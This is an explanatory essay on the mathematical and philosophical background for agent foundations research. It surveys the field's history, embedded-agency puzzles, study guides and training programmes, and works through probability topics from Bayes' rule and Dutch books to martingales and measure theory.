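# Mathematical and philosophical prerequisites for agent foundations research

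## What is agent foundations, and what does its research require a person to do?

Agent foundations seeks precise definitions and theorems about agents, their beliefs, their goals and their choices. An agent, loosely speaking, is anything that pursues goals by acting, such as a person, a chess program or a future AI system that runs a laboratory. Most people in the field came to it out of concern about powerful AI. They want to know exactly what such a system would be and what would make it safe. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair compares the aim to the theory of computation. That theory gave people a way to determine what machines can and cannot compute, and no comparable theory of agents exists yet.

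### Where the field came from

The name comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a system smarter than its designers, because such a system may find strategies that no tester imagined. Designers also need an exact statement of the problem the system should solve. They used computer chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible continuations and works backward from the final positions. Nobody can build the full tree, but the description makes clear what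 a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligence in general.

MIRI was the field's main home for about a decade. In 2021 and 2022 it supported the work on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for more promising plans. Then MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June, because Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, doubted that it would produce significant results in time. A network called AFFINE sought money for several former members but raised relatively little, according to a comment by one of its organisers on MIRI's newsletter. In 2026 the field consists of small, scattered groups. Dovetail runs research fellowships on a grant from ARIA, a British research funding agency. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel make up the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. It spent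 about $400,000 in the year before Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal for money to hire a third researcher. Iliad announced a March 2026 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, with room for about 35 people.

People may not all mean the same thing by "agent foundations". Issawiki's *Agent foundations* says the original agenda covered how to design agents that reason and decide reliably, as well as how to make AI systems tolerate their designers' mistakes and learn human values. It tentatively suggests that some people use the name only for the first part.

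### An agent inside a program

In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, most of which dates from 2015, Soares poses a puzzle in about a dozen lines of code. One program describes an entire universe, and a subroutine inside it describes an agent. The agent can take one of three actions, and the universe can end in one of three outcomes, ranked from best to worst as High, Medium and Low. The agent has a table that pairs actions with outcomes, and the universe has its own table.

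| Action | Outcome in the agent's table | Outcome in the universe's table |
|---|---|---|
| One | Low | Low |
| Two | High | Medium |
| Three | Medium | High |

When the program runs, the agent looks up High in its table, finds Two, and returns it. The universe then looks up Two and ends in Medium. Two rows of the agent's table are swapped, and anyone reading the code can see that Three would have been better. A general method for finding the best action seems just as obvious, since it only involves working out which outcome the agent would get from each action and picking the action with the best one.

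The difficulty lies in the words "would get". The subroutine contains no randomness and takes no input, so it always returns Two, just as 7 × 8 always gives 56. Asking what would happen if it returned Three means asking what would happen if a calculation had a different result. A claim about what would happen if something false were true is called a *counterfactual*. Ordinary logic doesn't help with this one because it counts any "if … then" statement with a false first half as true. "If the agent returns Three, the outcome is High" and "if the agent returns Three, the outcome is Low" are therefore both true.

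An obvious repair is to edit the program by replacing the agent with Three, then run the result. Here that gives High, as everyone expects, but it works because the program has a clearly marked place for the agent's answer. Suppose the universe also contained a second copy of the agent, playing against it in some game, or a machine that had read the agent's code and predicted its answer. The text of the program does not settle whether the edit should change the copy and the prediction as well, and editing one place can lead to the opposite advice from editing all of them. Rival decision theories disagree about which edit is right. Soares concluded that nobody knew how to identify the best action for such an agent, even with full knowledge of the universe and unlimited computing power.

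The agent in the puzzle is an *embedded agent*, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about. Textbooks usually draw the agent and its environment as separate boxes, with actions passing one way and observations the other. The environment is then a function that returns a result for any action, so "what if the agent did otherwise?" has a ready answer. Soares's universe takes no input, so it provides no such answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes further difficulties that arise because the agent is part of the world. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world, so it cannot represent everything in it. The agent also has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change and work against each other.

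If the agent's code ran to a million lines, someone could have every line and still not know what it returns, because they haven't had time to work it out. This is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares illustrates it with a ball that drops into a black box and leaves by one of two chutes. A person who doesn't know what machinery is inside is uncertain about a fact about the world, while a person who knows all the machinery but can't work out where it sends the ball is logically uncertain. Standard probability theory covers only the first case, because it assumes that reasoners know all the consequences of what they know. An embedded agent is logically uncertain whenever it thinks about itself, because while it deliberates it has not yet worked out what its own code will return.

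### The steps of the work

Puzzles like this one first have to be put into mathematical form. Dovetail's researchers say in *Our research agenda* that their problems lack well-defined success criteria, and that much of the work is finding definitions that people will come to agree on. According to their page on *Deconfusion*, they start with a strong intuition that certain formal objects should be definable. Altair, who helps lead the group, lists the activities that follow as getting less confused about a concept, defining it formally, checking the definition against key examples, and proving theorems. The group keeps a collection of these examples, including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap, a gas at equilibrium, biological evolution and human beings.

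A toy example shows how the steps fit together. Altair informally describes optimization as steering a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states. To turn this into a definition, let the world have finitely many possible states, and let a rule *f* give the next state for each. Say that the world optimizes for a set of states *T* if there is a set *B*, with more members than *T*, such that starting from any state in *B* puts the world in *T* after the same fixed number of steps.

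The next step is to test the definition on cases. A ball released anywhere on the sides of a valley comes to rest at the bottom, so many starting states lead to one, and the ball counts as an optimizer. Someone who wants a theory of dangerous AI may want to exclude the ball, or may accept it as the weakest kind of optimizer. A bottle cap is harder to classify. Water in a capped bottle stays where it is, so no large set of states shrinks into a small one, and the definition excludes the cap. Yet without the cap, the water would have spread across the floor. A rival definition, which compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, includes the cap but reintroduces counterfactuals.

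The rule *f* is reversible if no two states lead to the same next state. We can then prove that nothing in a reversible world optimizes for anything. If *B* has *k* members, they become *k* different states after one step, and there are still *k* of them after any number of steps, so they cannot fit into a set with fewer than *k* members.

The theorem is correct, and Joseph Liouville's theorem gives a similar result for the reversible laws of classical mechanics, with volume in place of counting. Applied to the state of the whole world, the definition therefore excludes the ball, evolution and every human being. The sensible conclusion is that the definition should not be applied to the whole world, rather than that there are no optimizers. The ball settles because friction passes its energy to the ground and the air, whose own states spread out as the ball's narrow down. A better definition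 has to refer to part of the world, so it needs an account of what makes a collection of states "a part", which is again the problem of defining the boundary between agent and environment.

Most of the steps in this sequence were ordinary analytic philosophy, including deciding what the word "optimization" is for, thinking up the bottle cap example, and choosing whether to give up the definition or the intuition. Stating the definition unambiguously and deriving its consequences were mathematics, and the derivation exposed a fault that the examples had missed. Demski describes a similar alternation in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. A Builder makes a proposal, a Breaker looks for a counterexample, and the Builder revises. The rounds begin informally and become formal later. Demski considers a fiddly technical objection good news, because it suggests that the Breaker could find nothing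 wrong with the idea in plain words.

One risk of the method, raised by a commenter on Demski's essay, is that it tempts people to treat each speculative counterexample as fatal, until they are exploring a small and contorted corner of the possible solutions. Demski replied that the Builder may argue back, and that a researcher who gets stuck should return to ideas that looked unpromising earlier. This is a fair defence of the rules, but researchers must still judge how much a given counterexample should count, without a theorem to settle the question.

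In formal work, revision often means loosening a theorem's assumptions. One of Altair's listed problems was to prove that a process that succeeds across many different worlds must build a model of the world it is in. The paper *General Agents Contain World Models* has since proved a result of this kind. Santiago Cifuentes, a Dovetail fellow, then extended it to agents that act partly at random and to worlds the agent sees only in part, according to the group's programme, *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*.

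None of these steps is an experiment. In the 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, Altair describes working days spent reading mathematics books, pacing, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and cannot recall ever needing an experiment. Altair thinks researchers already have the information they need about agents but don't yet understand it, much as Alan Turing needed some familiarity with computing, but no laboratory, to work out what computation is. A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, so a theory that does not apply to either gives little reason to trust it for stronger systems. Computation may also be a rare case of an everyday notion that formalises neatly.

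Both objections are strong. They show that a definition needs checking against things its inventor did not make up, even if proving a theorem about agents takes no experiment. A researcher who runs no experiments therefore has to look for those things deliberately.

### Reading, choosing a problem, proving

Organisations advertising jobs in the field ask for *mathematical maturity* more than for any particular course. This is the ability to read unfamiliar definitions, write correct proofs and turn a vague idea into a precise statement, whatever the subject. Dovetail wants fellows who can start research at the level of graduate mathematics and says that beyond this "there's no essential knowledge". Its organisers have met many undergraduates who qualify, all enthusiasts who had gone beyond what a science degree teaches. They also call many of their ideas "pre-mathematical", meaning that a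 project starts with finding the right formalism.

For example, a mature reader of the toy definition would ask at once what "more members" means if the world has infinitely many states. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, so we can no longer tell a large region from a small one by counting, and the definition needs some other notion of size. The reader might never have studied measure theory, which supplies one, but would know that something was missing and roughly what to look for.

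How much a person needs beyond this depends on what they are trying to do.

*Reading a paper* takes enough background to follow its definitions and check its steps. In the toy case, it means seeing why *k* states cannot fit into fewer than *k* places. Soares says a reader needs some computation, logic and probability to follow MIRI's work, but subjects such as topology and category theory are "not necessary" for understanding it, though often useful for new research. Dovetail estimates that people who already know the mathematics need roughly six weeks to learn enough of the field's concepts to see how those concepts relate to the research problems.

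*Choosing a problem* calls for a different skill. The person has to judge whether an answer would matter, and whether the question is yet clear enough to have one. Someone who followed the reversibility proof perfectly could still spend a year refining a definition that should have been abandoned. Demski suggests playing Builder and Breaker on the whole problem of AI risk until a vague but plausible plan emerges, then asking which of its terms need a stricter definition before anyone could judge the plan. These tend to be "agent", "optimization", "values" and "beliefs". In *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers of a month-long seminar near Prague in spring 2026 call the search for philosophical groundwork the most useful thing to train people in at present. They report that their thirty participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge them on output. They also concede that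 they cannot measure whether the training worked, so their view of its value is little more than the opinion of experienced people.

*Proving something new* takes the most mathematics and the most time. In Dovetail's experience, ten weeks is usually too short for big results. Altair, a year into full-time work, expected a pace like that of a doctorate, with something fit to write up as a paper by the end of the third year and a substantial body of results by the end of the sixth. Altair put their own mathematics at that point at about the level of someone halfway through the first semester of graduate school. They had found that if they tried to learn all of mathematics first, they would never start the research. Instead, they made it a rule to start from a problem and take up a new field only after it would already have helped a few times. Altair knew almost nothing about dynamical systems,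 the study of how states change over time, until one question after another led there.

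## What do study guides and training programmes ask for?

Altair put off new mathematics until a problem called for it. A newcomer who doesn't yet have a problem needs another way to choose what to study. Several researchers have published study guides listing the subjects, books or papers they recommend, but their advice differs a great deal. The programmes that train or hire newcomers also publish entry requirements, which overlap surprisingly little with the study guides.

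### MIRI's guide and Wentworth's

Soares's guide for MIRI, the source of the puzzle about the agent inside a program, is mainly a reading list. The basics are set theory, computability, logic, probability, statistics, machine learning and artificial intelligence, though often the reader needs only the opening chapters of a textbook. The reader then picks one research topic to study in depth, and how much more mathematics this takes depends on the topic. Someone who wants to study how a system could trust a more capable successor needs a grounding in first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical proofs. For corrigibility, the study of AI systems that cooperate when people correct them, "a paper or two" was enough.

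The list is now mostly of historical interest. MIRI added a notice in 2019 that the text had changed little since 2015, and another in 2022 that repeated this and added that MIRI was hiring less. The 2019 notice also included two answers that Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, gives when people ask what mathematics to study. One is to take the introductory class in every subfield, because Garrabrant has found the later classes much less helpful. The other is to learn enough mathematics to understand all the fixed-point theorems. A *fixed point* is an input that a function sends to itself, as squaring sends 1 to 1, and the theorems give conditions that guarantee one exists. Garrabrant thinks the two answers are nearly the same, since fixed-point theorems come from all over mathematics.

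Garrabrant later reconstructed the reasoning behind MIRI's list. In this reconstruction, people who want a solid understanding of something in terms of its parts should start with mathematics, and should favour breadth and foundations if the field has not settled its basic concepts. Those who want to understand minds might then give a little more attention to knowledge (logic, probability, information theory, topology), optimization (machine learning, game theory, calculus, decision theory) and algorithms. Garrabrant advised people planning to study for two years before asking MIRI for a job to talk to someone there first.

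John Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) is far longer. Wentworth, who works on abstraction and agency, recommends programming, linear algebra, differential equations, convex optimization, Bayesian probability and microeconomics as foundations. He follows these with causality, information theory, algorithms, game theory, control theory, dynamical systems and statistical mechanics. He also includes biology and economics because cells and markets give a theorist real examples of agent-like systems to study. Learning most of this took him five or six years, from the end of high school to the end of college. He doesn't think anyone needs all of it, since each subject adds to the ideas a person can draw on. He suggests keeping ten to twenty hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them.

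### Lists in use in 2026

Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) is for people who want to join her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. The programme aims to build a theory of agents and alignment on computational learning theory, the study of what a learner can achieve with limited data and computing time. She still uses the list with the people she mentors and keeps it "more or less up-to-date". It starts with eight books, on complexity, lambda calculus, tree automata, functional analysis, probability, information theory, game theory and category theory. Next come books on learning and sequential decisions, then research papers on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) and papers on agent foundations, several of them by Kosoy. She marks the chapters that matter most and says she hasn't read every book from cover to cover.

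The Iliad Intensive is a month-long, full-time course on AI alignment for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The technical prerequisites listed in the materials that Iliad (2026) released in May are deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science. The organisers also call general mathematical maturity very valuable.

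The course's Agency cluster takes up four days. One day covers reinforcement learning and another covers world models. A third covers idealised agents, including AIXI, a perfect learner that no real computer could run, and the axioms under which a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, represents an agent's preferences. The remaining day covers agent foundations itself, including coherence arguments, Löb's theorem, self-modification, logical uncertainty, decision theory and the thermodynamics of optimization. Soares had given several of these topics their own reading lists.

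Dovetail requires no particular subjects, but its 2026 call for fellows lists the mathematics the group uses, including dynamical systems, probability, measure theory, information theory and ergodic theory (the study of the long-run averages of changing systems).

In the table below, "optional" marks subjects Soares thought useful but unnecessary, and "taught" marks material Iliad covers in its Agency cluster. Dovetail's column lists fields the group works in or is curious about, not requirements.

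| Subject | Soares | Wentworth | Kosoy | Iliad | Dovetail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Basic | Bayesian | Graduate level | Prerequisite | In use |
| Analysis and measure theory | – | Skip the core analysis courses | Functional analysis | Calculus only | Measure theory, ergodic theory |
| Linear algebra | Optional | Core | – | Prerequisite | – |
| Logic | Basic; more for some topics | Main ideas only | – | Löb's theorem taught | – |
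| Computability, algorithms, complexity | Computability basic, complexity optional | Algorithms | Complexity, lambda calculus, automata | Some | – |
| Information theory | – | Yes | Yes | Prerequisite | In use |
| Machine learning | For context | Yes, built from scratch | Learning theory, reinforcement learning theory | Deep learning prerequisite, reinforcement learning taught | Curious about the theory |
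| Decision and game theory | By topic | Game theory | Both | Decision theory taught | – |
| Category theory and topology | Optional | Skip topology | Category theory | – | – |
| Natural science and economics | – | Physics, biology, economics | – | Thermodynamics of optimization taught | – |
| Philosophy of mind or action | – | – | – | – | – |

Probability is the only subject that all five rely on, but they differ on the level. Soares and Wentworth recommend the opening chapters of E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, while Kosoy recommends a graduate textbook by Rick Durrett.

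Machine learning seems to have become more important. Soares said in 2014 that a person could understand MIRI's research without knowing how current AI systems worked, while Iliad's organisers now put deep learning first among their prerequisites, largely because their course spends more days on neural networks than on agents. Dovetail's leaders say that none of their research involves machine learning as such, though they expect their theorems to apply to it.

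### What gets a person in

When Kosoy offered to mentor people in 2026 through PIBBSS, a summer research fellowship, she asked applicants for a strong background in mathematics and experience of mathematical research, including non-trivial original theorems they had already proved. She considered a publication or preprint highly desirable, and familiarity with the fields on her reading list only a bonus. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs, but did not insist on credentials. The projects were more modest than these requirements suggest. A typical fellow would take an existing idea from the agenda and write a more rigorous account of it, possibly proving some basic results.

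Dovetail asks only for mathematical maturity and is open to undergraduates who have it, as it was in the previous round (Dovetail, 2025). Like Kosoy, it doesn't require any one subject and is looking for research ability, but the two accept different evidence of that ability. Kosoy wants applicants to have already proved a new theorem. Dovetail's leaders hold a short interview and then an hour-long one about possible projects, after which they pay the applicant £200 to spend six to ten hours on a proposal. In a notice on the group's behalf, Oxford Mathematics (2026) asked for "strong mathematical research ability, regardless of prior experience in AI safety", which is close to Kosoy's standard. Still, a talented undergraduate who has never proved anything new could pass Dovetail's test and not Kosoy's. The condition that ruled out the most people in 2026 was probably that fellows had to live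 in the UK, which the terms of Dovetail's grant required.

The Iliad Intensive is easier to enter. Its organisers look mainly for mathematical expertise, which usually comes with a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. They also look for research experience, general competence and motivation. The April 2026 course had 16 participants from 40 applicants. One prospective applicant, who was not a mathematics student, had taken courses in calculus and probability and had studied linear algebra and real analysis on their own. An organiser told them that this would probably have been enough for April, but could not say how the entry standard would change. Iliad announced that it would select people for the later 2026 courses by "estimated mathematical strength".

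That reply is encouraging, but it is only about admission. The question did not cover how well such a person would have coped with a day on Löb's theorem. The course was also in its first run, with 40 applicants, which makes it a poor guide to later runs. Iliad's separate three-month fellowship is mainly for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, or people with equivalent experience, because fellows must produce their own research.

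Applicants can also be too advanced for a programme. According to the *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, some early applicants did not get a place because their mathematics was too weak, and others because it was too advanced for the organiser to help them.

### Breadth, depth and the analysis course

Wentworth argues for breadth because the first course in a subject adds more than later ones. It teaches a person what kinds of questions the subject deals with and what tools it has, so that they can look up the rest when they need it. He also argues that if a field's usual tools were enough for a problem, people would understand the problem by now, so the missing tool probably has to come from another field. This second argument is weaker, because the missing tool might lie deep inside a familiar field, where someone who had taken only one course would not recognise it,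 or it might not exist yet.

One reader of the guide suggested amending it to include studying one to three narrow topics in extreme depth, because at some depth a topic starts to change how a person sees everything else. The reader's example was formal grammars, normally a chapter of theoretical computer science. Someone who knows them thoroughly can look at a file format and estimate how easily an attacker could exploit the software that reads it, since a more complex grammar gives the writer of a file more control over that software. The reader added that people who always stop at the basics learn not to look at details, which is a serious problem in a field whose results are proofs.

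Garrabrant also favours introductory classes, but in every subfield of mathematics, which would include topology and abstract algebra. Wentworth's advice covers science and engineering, and he would skip the introductory courses in topology, abstract algebra and real analysis (the rigorous theory of limits behind calculus). He considers the first analysis course mostly useless in practice except for teaching people to write proofs, which they can learn elsewhere. Its useful parts turn up again in courses on differential equations, theoretical mechanics or mathematical finance, which is where Wentworth learned the measure theory he needed.

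Another reader objected that most undergraduate mathematics degrees culminate in analysis, algebra and topology, and that higher mathematics depends on them. Wentworth conceded that his college, Harvey Mudd, taught them unusually early. He therefore advised students elsewhere to go straight to graduate courses, though he admitted this would not suit everyone.

Kosoy's list contains the kind of material that Wentworth would leave until later. She singles out four chapters on functional analysis, which extends linear algebra to spaces with infinitely many dimensions, and three chapters of Durrett, which in the current edition cover martingales, Markov chains and ergodic theorems. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value always equals the present one, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Wentworth has met martingales too, and calls them "kind of niche"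 outside finance. The two judgements are compatible, because Kosoy wants to prove how a learner will perform in the long run, for which martingales are a standard tool, while Wentworth wants to be able to model any system he comes across. Wentworth did learn measure theory, but he objects to the effort a full course in it takes.

A reader who had taken many of the courses wished for something in between, one book collecting the few concepts from each subject that are useful far outside it. Examples are the definition of a limit in analysis, symmetry in algebra, and "almost everywhere" in measure theory, which means everywhere except on a set of size zero.

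Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, avoids the choice by writing for people who already have a field. Levine groups open problems under logic, probability, algebra and analysis, so that working mathematicians can start with what they know. He advises them to pick a problem whose language is familiar, reduce it to the simplest interesting case and start proving things. This advice doesn't help students who have no specialism yet. Levine refers people who want to be taught the theory to the Iliad Intensive.

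Wentworth wrote his guide for students, who could easily misread it as a syllabus. One commenter called the list "legitimately too big" and thought a good mentor would be worth more than any set of recommendations. Wentworth says he studied most of the subjects because they were relevant to a problem that interested him at the time, so someone who worked through the list from top to bottom would not be learning as he did. In practice, his approach is fairly close to Altair's.

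### Does each list mirror its author?

Wentworth says the recommendations vary because researchers tend to recommend the paths they took themselves, and those paths were wildly different. He says his guide largely reflects his own path. MIRI's list also fits this explanation, since Garrabrant believes that Soares learned a lot of mathematics from the books on it. Learning theory fills much of Kosoy's list but is missing from Wentworth's. When a commenter on his guide asked about the omission, the answer was that learning theory had never produced a practically useful result.

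But the explanation combines two claims, that authors recommend what their research needs and that they recommend what they happened to study. The first is better supported. Garrabrant endorsed the reasoning behind MIRI's list despite having read almost none of the books on it. Wentworth recommends statistical mechanics, and says that not taking it was "probably my biggest mistake" in choosing undergraduate courses. Kosoy recommends books that she hasn't finished.

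What a course list includes also depends on its purpose, and two lists from MIRI differ greatly for this reason. The earlier one included functional programming, numerical analysis and quantum computing. As Soares understood it, that list was meant to cover anything that seemed useful or somewhat relevant. He dropped those subjects because he wanted only what a reader needed directly to understand MIRI's current work.

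About twenty people contributed to Iliad's materials, so its prerequisites can't reflect one person's education. Those prerequisites are also the most conventional of the lists, close to the early years of a technical degree with deep learning added. This suggests that the odder entries in other lists, such as tree automata or synthetic biology, come from individual research interests, and that the topics the lists share come from the field. The inference is tentative because committees tend to settle on conventional lists whatever the subject.

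None of these lists comes with evidence that people who followed it did better than people who followed another. The closest is a comment from a reader who returned to Wentworth's guide after four years and realised they had studied what was on it. They had enjoyed the material and found it useful for modelling the world, but did not yet know whether it would help them improve the world. They would have added category theory.

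### The missing philosophy

None of the lists includes a textbook or course on the philosophy of mind, which asks what beliefs, desires and minds are, or on the philosophy of action, which asks how the things a person does differ from the things that happen to them. Soares's list comes closest to academic philosophy, with a textbook on decision theory and a long work by William MacAskill on moral uncertainty. Soares and Wentworth both recommend Yudkowsky's essays, which contain much of the philosophy behind MIRI's outlook. Wentworth also recommends Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as preparation for thinking about self-reflection and agency. The entries closest to philosophy on Kosoy's list are agent foundations papers. Iliad's day on world models draws on neuroscience and cognitive science, while Dovetail lists only mathematics.

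A few people have pointed out the gap or partly filled it. One reader told Wentworth that newcomers should "absolutely read some philosophy" from outside the online community where Wentworth published, and suggested Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and the best-known papers of W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett. *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, the guide for the small Moonshot Alignment Program, lists philosophy of mind among the four disciplines the field draws on. Levine uses Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this helps predict its behaviour. Levine finds this increasingly reasonable for AI agents, and asks mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to measure them.

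The omission is odd because much of the work of finding definitions is philosophical. The writers may think that the field's own essays teach enough philosophy, or they may have come from mathematics and computing and never read academic philosophy. If researchers mostly recommend what they have used in their own work, the omission is better evidence about their backgrounds than about whether academic philosophy would help.

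## How much probability and measure theory is needed?

One example covers much of the distance between the opening chapters of Jaynes and Durrett's graduate textbook. Someone picks one of two coins with equal chance. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads with probability 0.8. An agent that doesn't know which coin it has gives each a *prior* probability of 1/2, which is its probability before an observation. After a flip it moves to a *posterior*, its probability once it has taken the flip into account. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, where the bar means "given":

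P(biased | heads) = P(biased) × P(heads | biased) / P(heads)

The probability of picking the biased coin and getting heads is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For the fair coin it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so P(heads) is 0.65. After heads, the posterior probability that the coin is biased is 0.4 / 0.65, or about 0.615. After tails, it is 0.1 / 0.35, or about 0.286.

### Why an agent should follow the rules

The axioms of probability require that no probability is negative, that certain truths have probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible alternatives add up. Suppose an agent breaks the last axiom by assigning probability 0.6 to a coin being biased and 0.6 to it being fair. It would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is biased, and also for one that pays $1 if the coin is fair. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 on tickets that together pay exactly $1.

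A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a Dutch book exists against any betting prices that violate the probability axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets makes a Dutch book against prices that obey the axioms.

David Lewis devised a similar argument for updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent plans to keep its probability for "biased" at 0.5 even if the flip lands heads. Before the flip, a bookmaker sells the agent a $16 ticket that pays $26 if the coin is biased, and promises a refund if the flip lands tails. The agent finds this fair, since its present probability for "biased" given heads is 16/26. The bookmaker also sells it, for $1.95, a ticket that pays $3 on heads, which is fair at a probability of 0.65. If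 the flip lands tails, the agent gets its $16 back but loses the $1.95. If the flip lands heads, the agent collects $3 and sells the first ticket back for $13, a fair price at its unchanged probability of 0.5. It has then received $16 in total for tickets that cost $17.95, so it again loses $1.95.

An agent could avoid these losses by refusing to bet, and a bookmaker could reverse every bet and give it a sure gain. So the argument is better read as showing a fault in how the agent evaluates bets, because it considers each bet fair when the bets together cannot be. Even this reading assumes that probabilities fix the prices an agent finds fair, which presupposes part of the conclusion. Lewis's version also requires that the agent choose its updating plan in advance and that the things it might learn be mutually exclusive, like heads and tails.

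The Dutch book argument is least convincing for logical truths. An agent that gives probability 0.5 to a true but unproved theorem is open to a Dutch book, yet 0.5 may be the most sensible response to its evidence. Embedded agents are constantly in this position, which is why some researchers look for rules for assigning probabilities to logical sentences.

### Beliefs that settle down

Before the flip, the agent can calculate that its credence that the coin is biased will be 0.615 with probability 0.65 and 0.286 with probability 0.35. The weighted average is 0.5, which is its current credence. This is because multiplying each posterior by the chance of reaching it cancels the division in Bayes' rule and leaves 0.4 + 0.1, the total probability that the coin is biased. If an agent expects its confidence to rise on average, it should already be more confident.

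A Bayesian's successive beliefs are therefore a martingale, like the gambler's fortune in a fair game. A theorem of Joseph Doob's implies that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 settles to a limit with probability 1. To see why, suppose the agent's probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is biased. A trader buys a ticket whenever the price falls to 0.3 or below and sells it when the price reaches 0.7 or above. Each completed round earns at least 40 cents, and an unsold ticket can lose at most 30 cents. Trading at fair prices earns nothing on average, so the expected number of completed rounds is at most 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, however long the trading lasts. The price therefore has probability zero of swinging between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, and the same reasoning works for any other pair of prices.

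Here the beliefs also converge to the truth. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If the coin is fair and twenty flips produce ten heads, the odds fall from 1:1 to about 1:87.

But the theorem's "probability 1" is the agent's own probability, which covers only the two coins it has considered. Suppose the coin really lands heads with probability 0.65. The agent will become almost certain that the coin is fair, because that is the slightly better of two wrong descriptions. At about 0.661, the two descriptions do equally badly, and the agent's confidence swings between extremes forever. Such cases are ruled out by assuming *realizability*, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Much of learning theory deals with what can be guaranteed without this assumption.

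### Where elementary probability runs out

A belief "settles down" over an endless sequence of flips, and endless sequences are hard to handle with elementary probability. If a fair coin is flipped for ever, the probability that the first *n* flips match a particular sequence is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so each sequence has probability zero. With one die, we can find the chance of an even number by adding the chances of 2, 4 and 6, but adding the zero probabilities of individual sequences will not give the chance that the proportion of heads tends to one half.

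The solution is to assign probabilities to sets of sequences. The set of all sequences that begin heads, tails, heads has probability 1/8, and we can build more complicated sets from sets like this one. A *σ-algebra* (sigma-algebra) is a collection of sets that includes the whole space, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any finite or infinite list of its members. A *measure* gives each set in the collection a non-negative size and has *countable additivity*, which means that the size of the union of any finite or infinite list of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes. A probability measure gives the whole space size 1.

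For example, "heads comes up eventually" is the union of "the first head is on flip 1", "the first head is on flip 2", and so on, so its probability is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Carathéodory's extension theorem guarantees that the probabilities of finite initial sequences of flips extend in exactly one way to the σ-algebra those events generate, which includes sets such as "the proportion of heads tends to one half". The σ-algebra has to leave some sets out, because the axiom of choice implies that some are so irregular that no countably additive probability measure can include them and still be unchanged when heads and tails are swapped on any one flip.

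An agent's history is likewise an infinite sequence of actions and observations, and the agent's policy and environment together determine the probability of each finite initial segment.

Countable additivity is more controversial than the other axioms. It rules out a lottery in which every whole number has the same chance, because a chance of zero for each number adds up to zero and any larger chance adds up to infinity. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, both refused to require it for that reason or similar ones. Infinite sets of bets are also treacherous. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, discusses a series of bets on a fair coin that the philosopher Vann McGee invented:

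- Bet 1 loses £1 if the first flip is heads and wins £3 if it is tails.
- Bet 2 loses £4 if the first tail comes on flip 1 and wins £12 if it comes on flip 2.
- Bet 3 loses £12 if the first tail comes on flip 2 and wins £32 if it comes on flip 3.

The series continues in this way, and each bet has an expected gain of £1. But someone who takes all the bets always loses £1. If the first tail comes on flip 1, they win £3 and lose £4. If it comes on flip 2, they lose £1, win £12 and lose £12. The first *n* bets together have an expected gain of £*n*, but all of them together have an expected loss of £1.

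The expectation of a limit can differ from the limit of the expectations. The dominated convergence theorem implies that the two agree if all the running totals stay within a fixed bound. McGee's running totals have no such bound because his stakes grow without limit. The statistician David Freedman proved that if infinite sets of bets must have bounded running totals, a Dutch book exists against any agent that violates countable additivity.

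Lopez-Wild replaces Freedman's bound with the condition that the expected running totals tend to the expected final total. This condition is less secure. Suppose an agent that believes in the whole-number lottery pays £1 for a £1 ticket on "some number comes up" and gives away a £1 ticket on each number. It always ends £1 down and is never down by more than that along the way, so this is a Dutch book by Freedman's standard. But by the agent's own probabilities, the expected total is zero after any finite number of bets and minus £1 after all of them, so the bets fail Lopez-Wild's condition. Proofs about agents that act forever often exchange limits and expectations, and a reader who can't tell when this is legitimate has to take the proof on trust.

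*Conditional expectation* is the general form of updating. After *n* flips, an agent can sort the possible cases into 2ⁿ groups, one for each sequence of results it might have seen. The unions of these groups form a small σ-algebra, which represents what the agent knows by then. Given this σ-algebra, the conditional expectation of a quantity equals, throughout each group, the quantity's average over that group. For example, suppose a quantity is 1 if the coin is biased and 0 if it is fair. After one flip, its conditional expectation is 0.615 in every case that begins with heads and 0.286 in every case that begins with tails, which are the posteriors from Bayes' rule.

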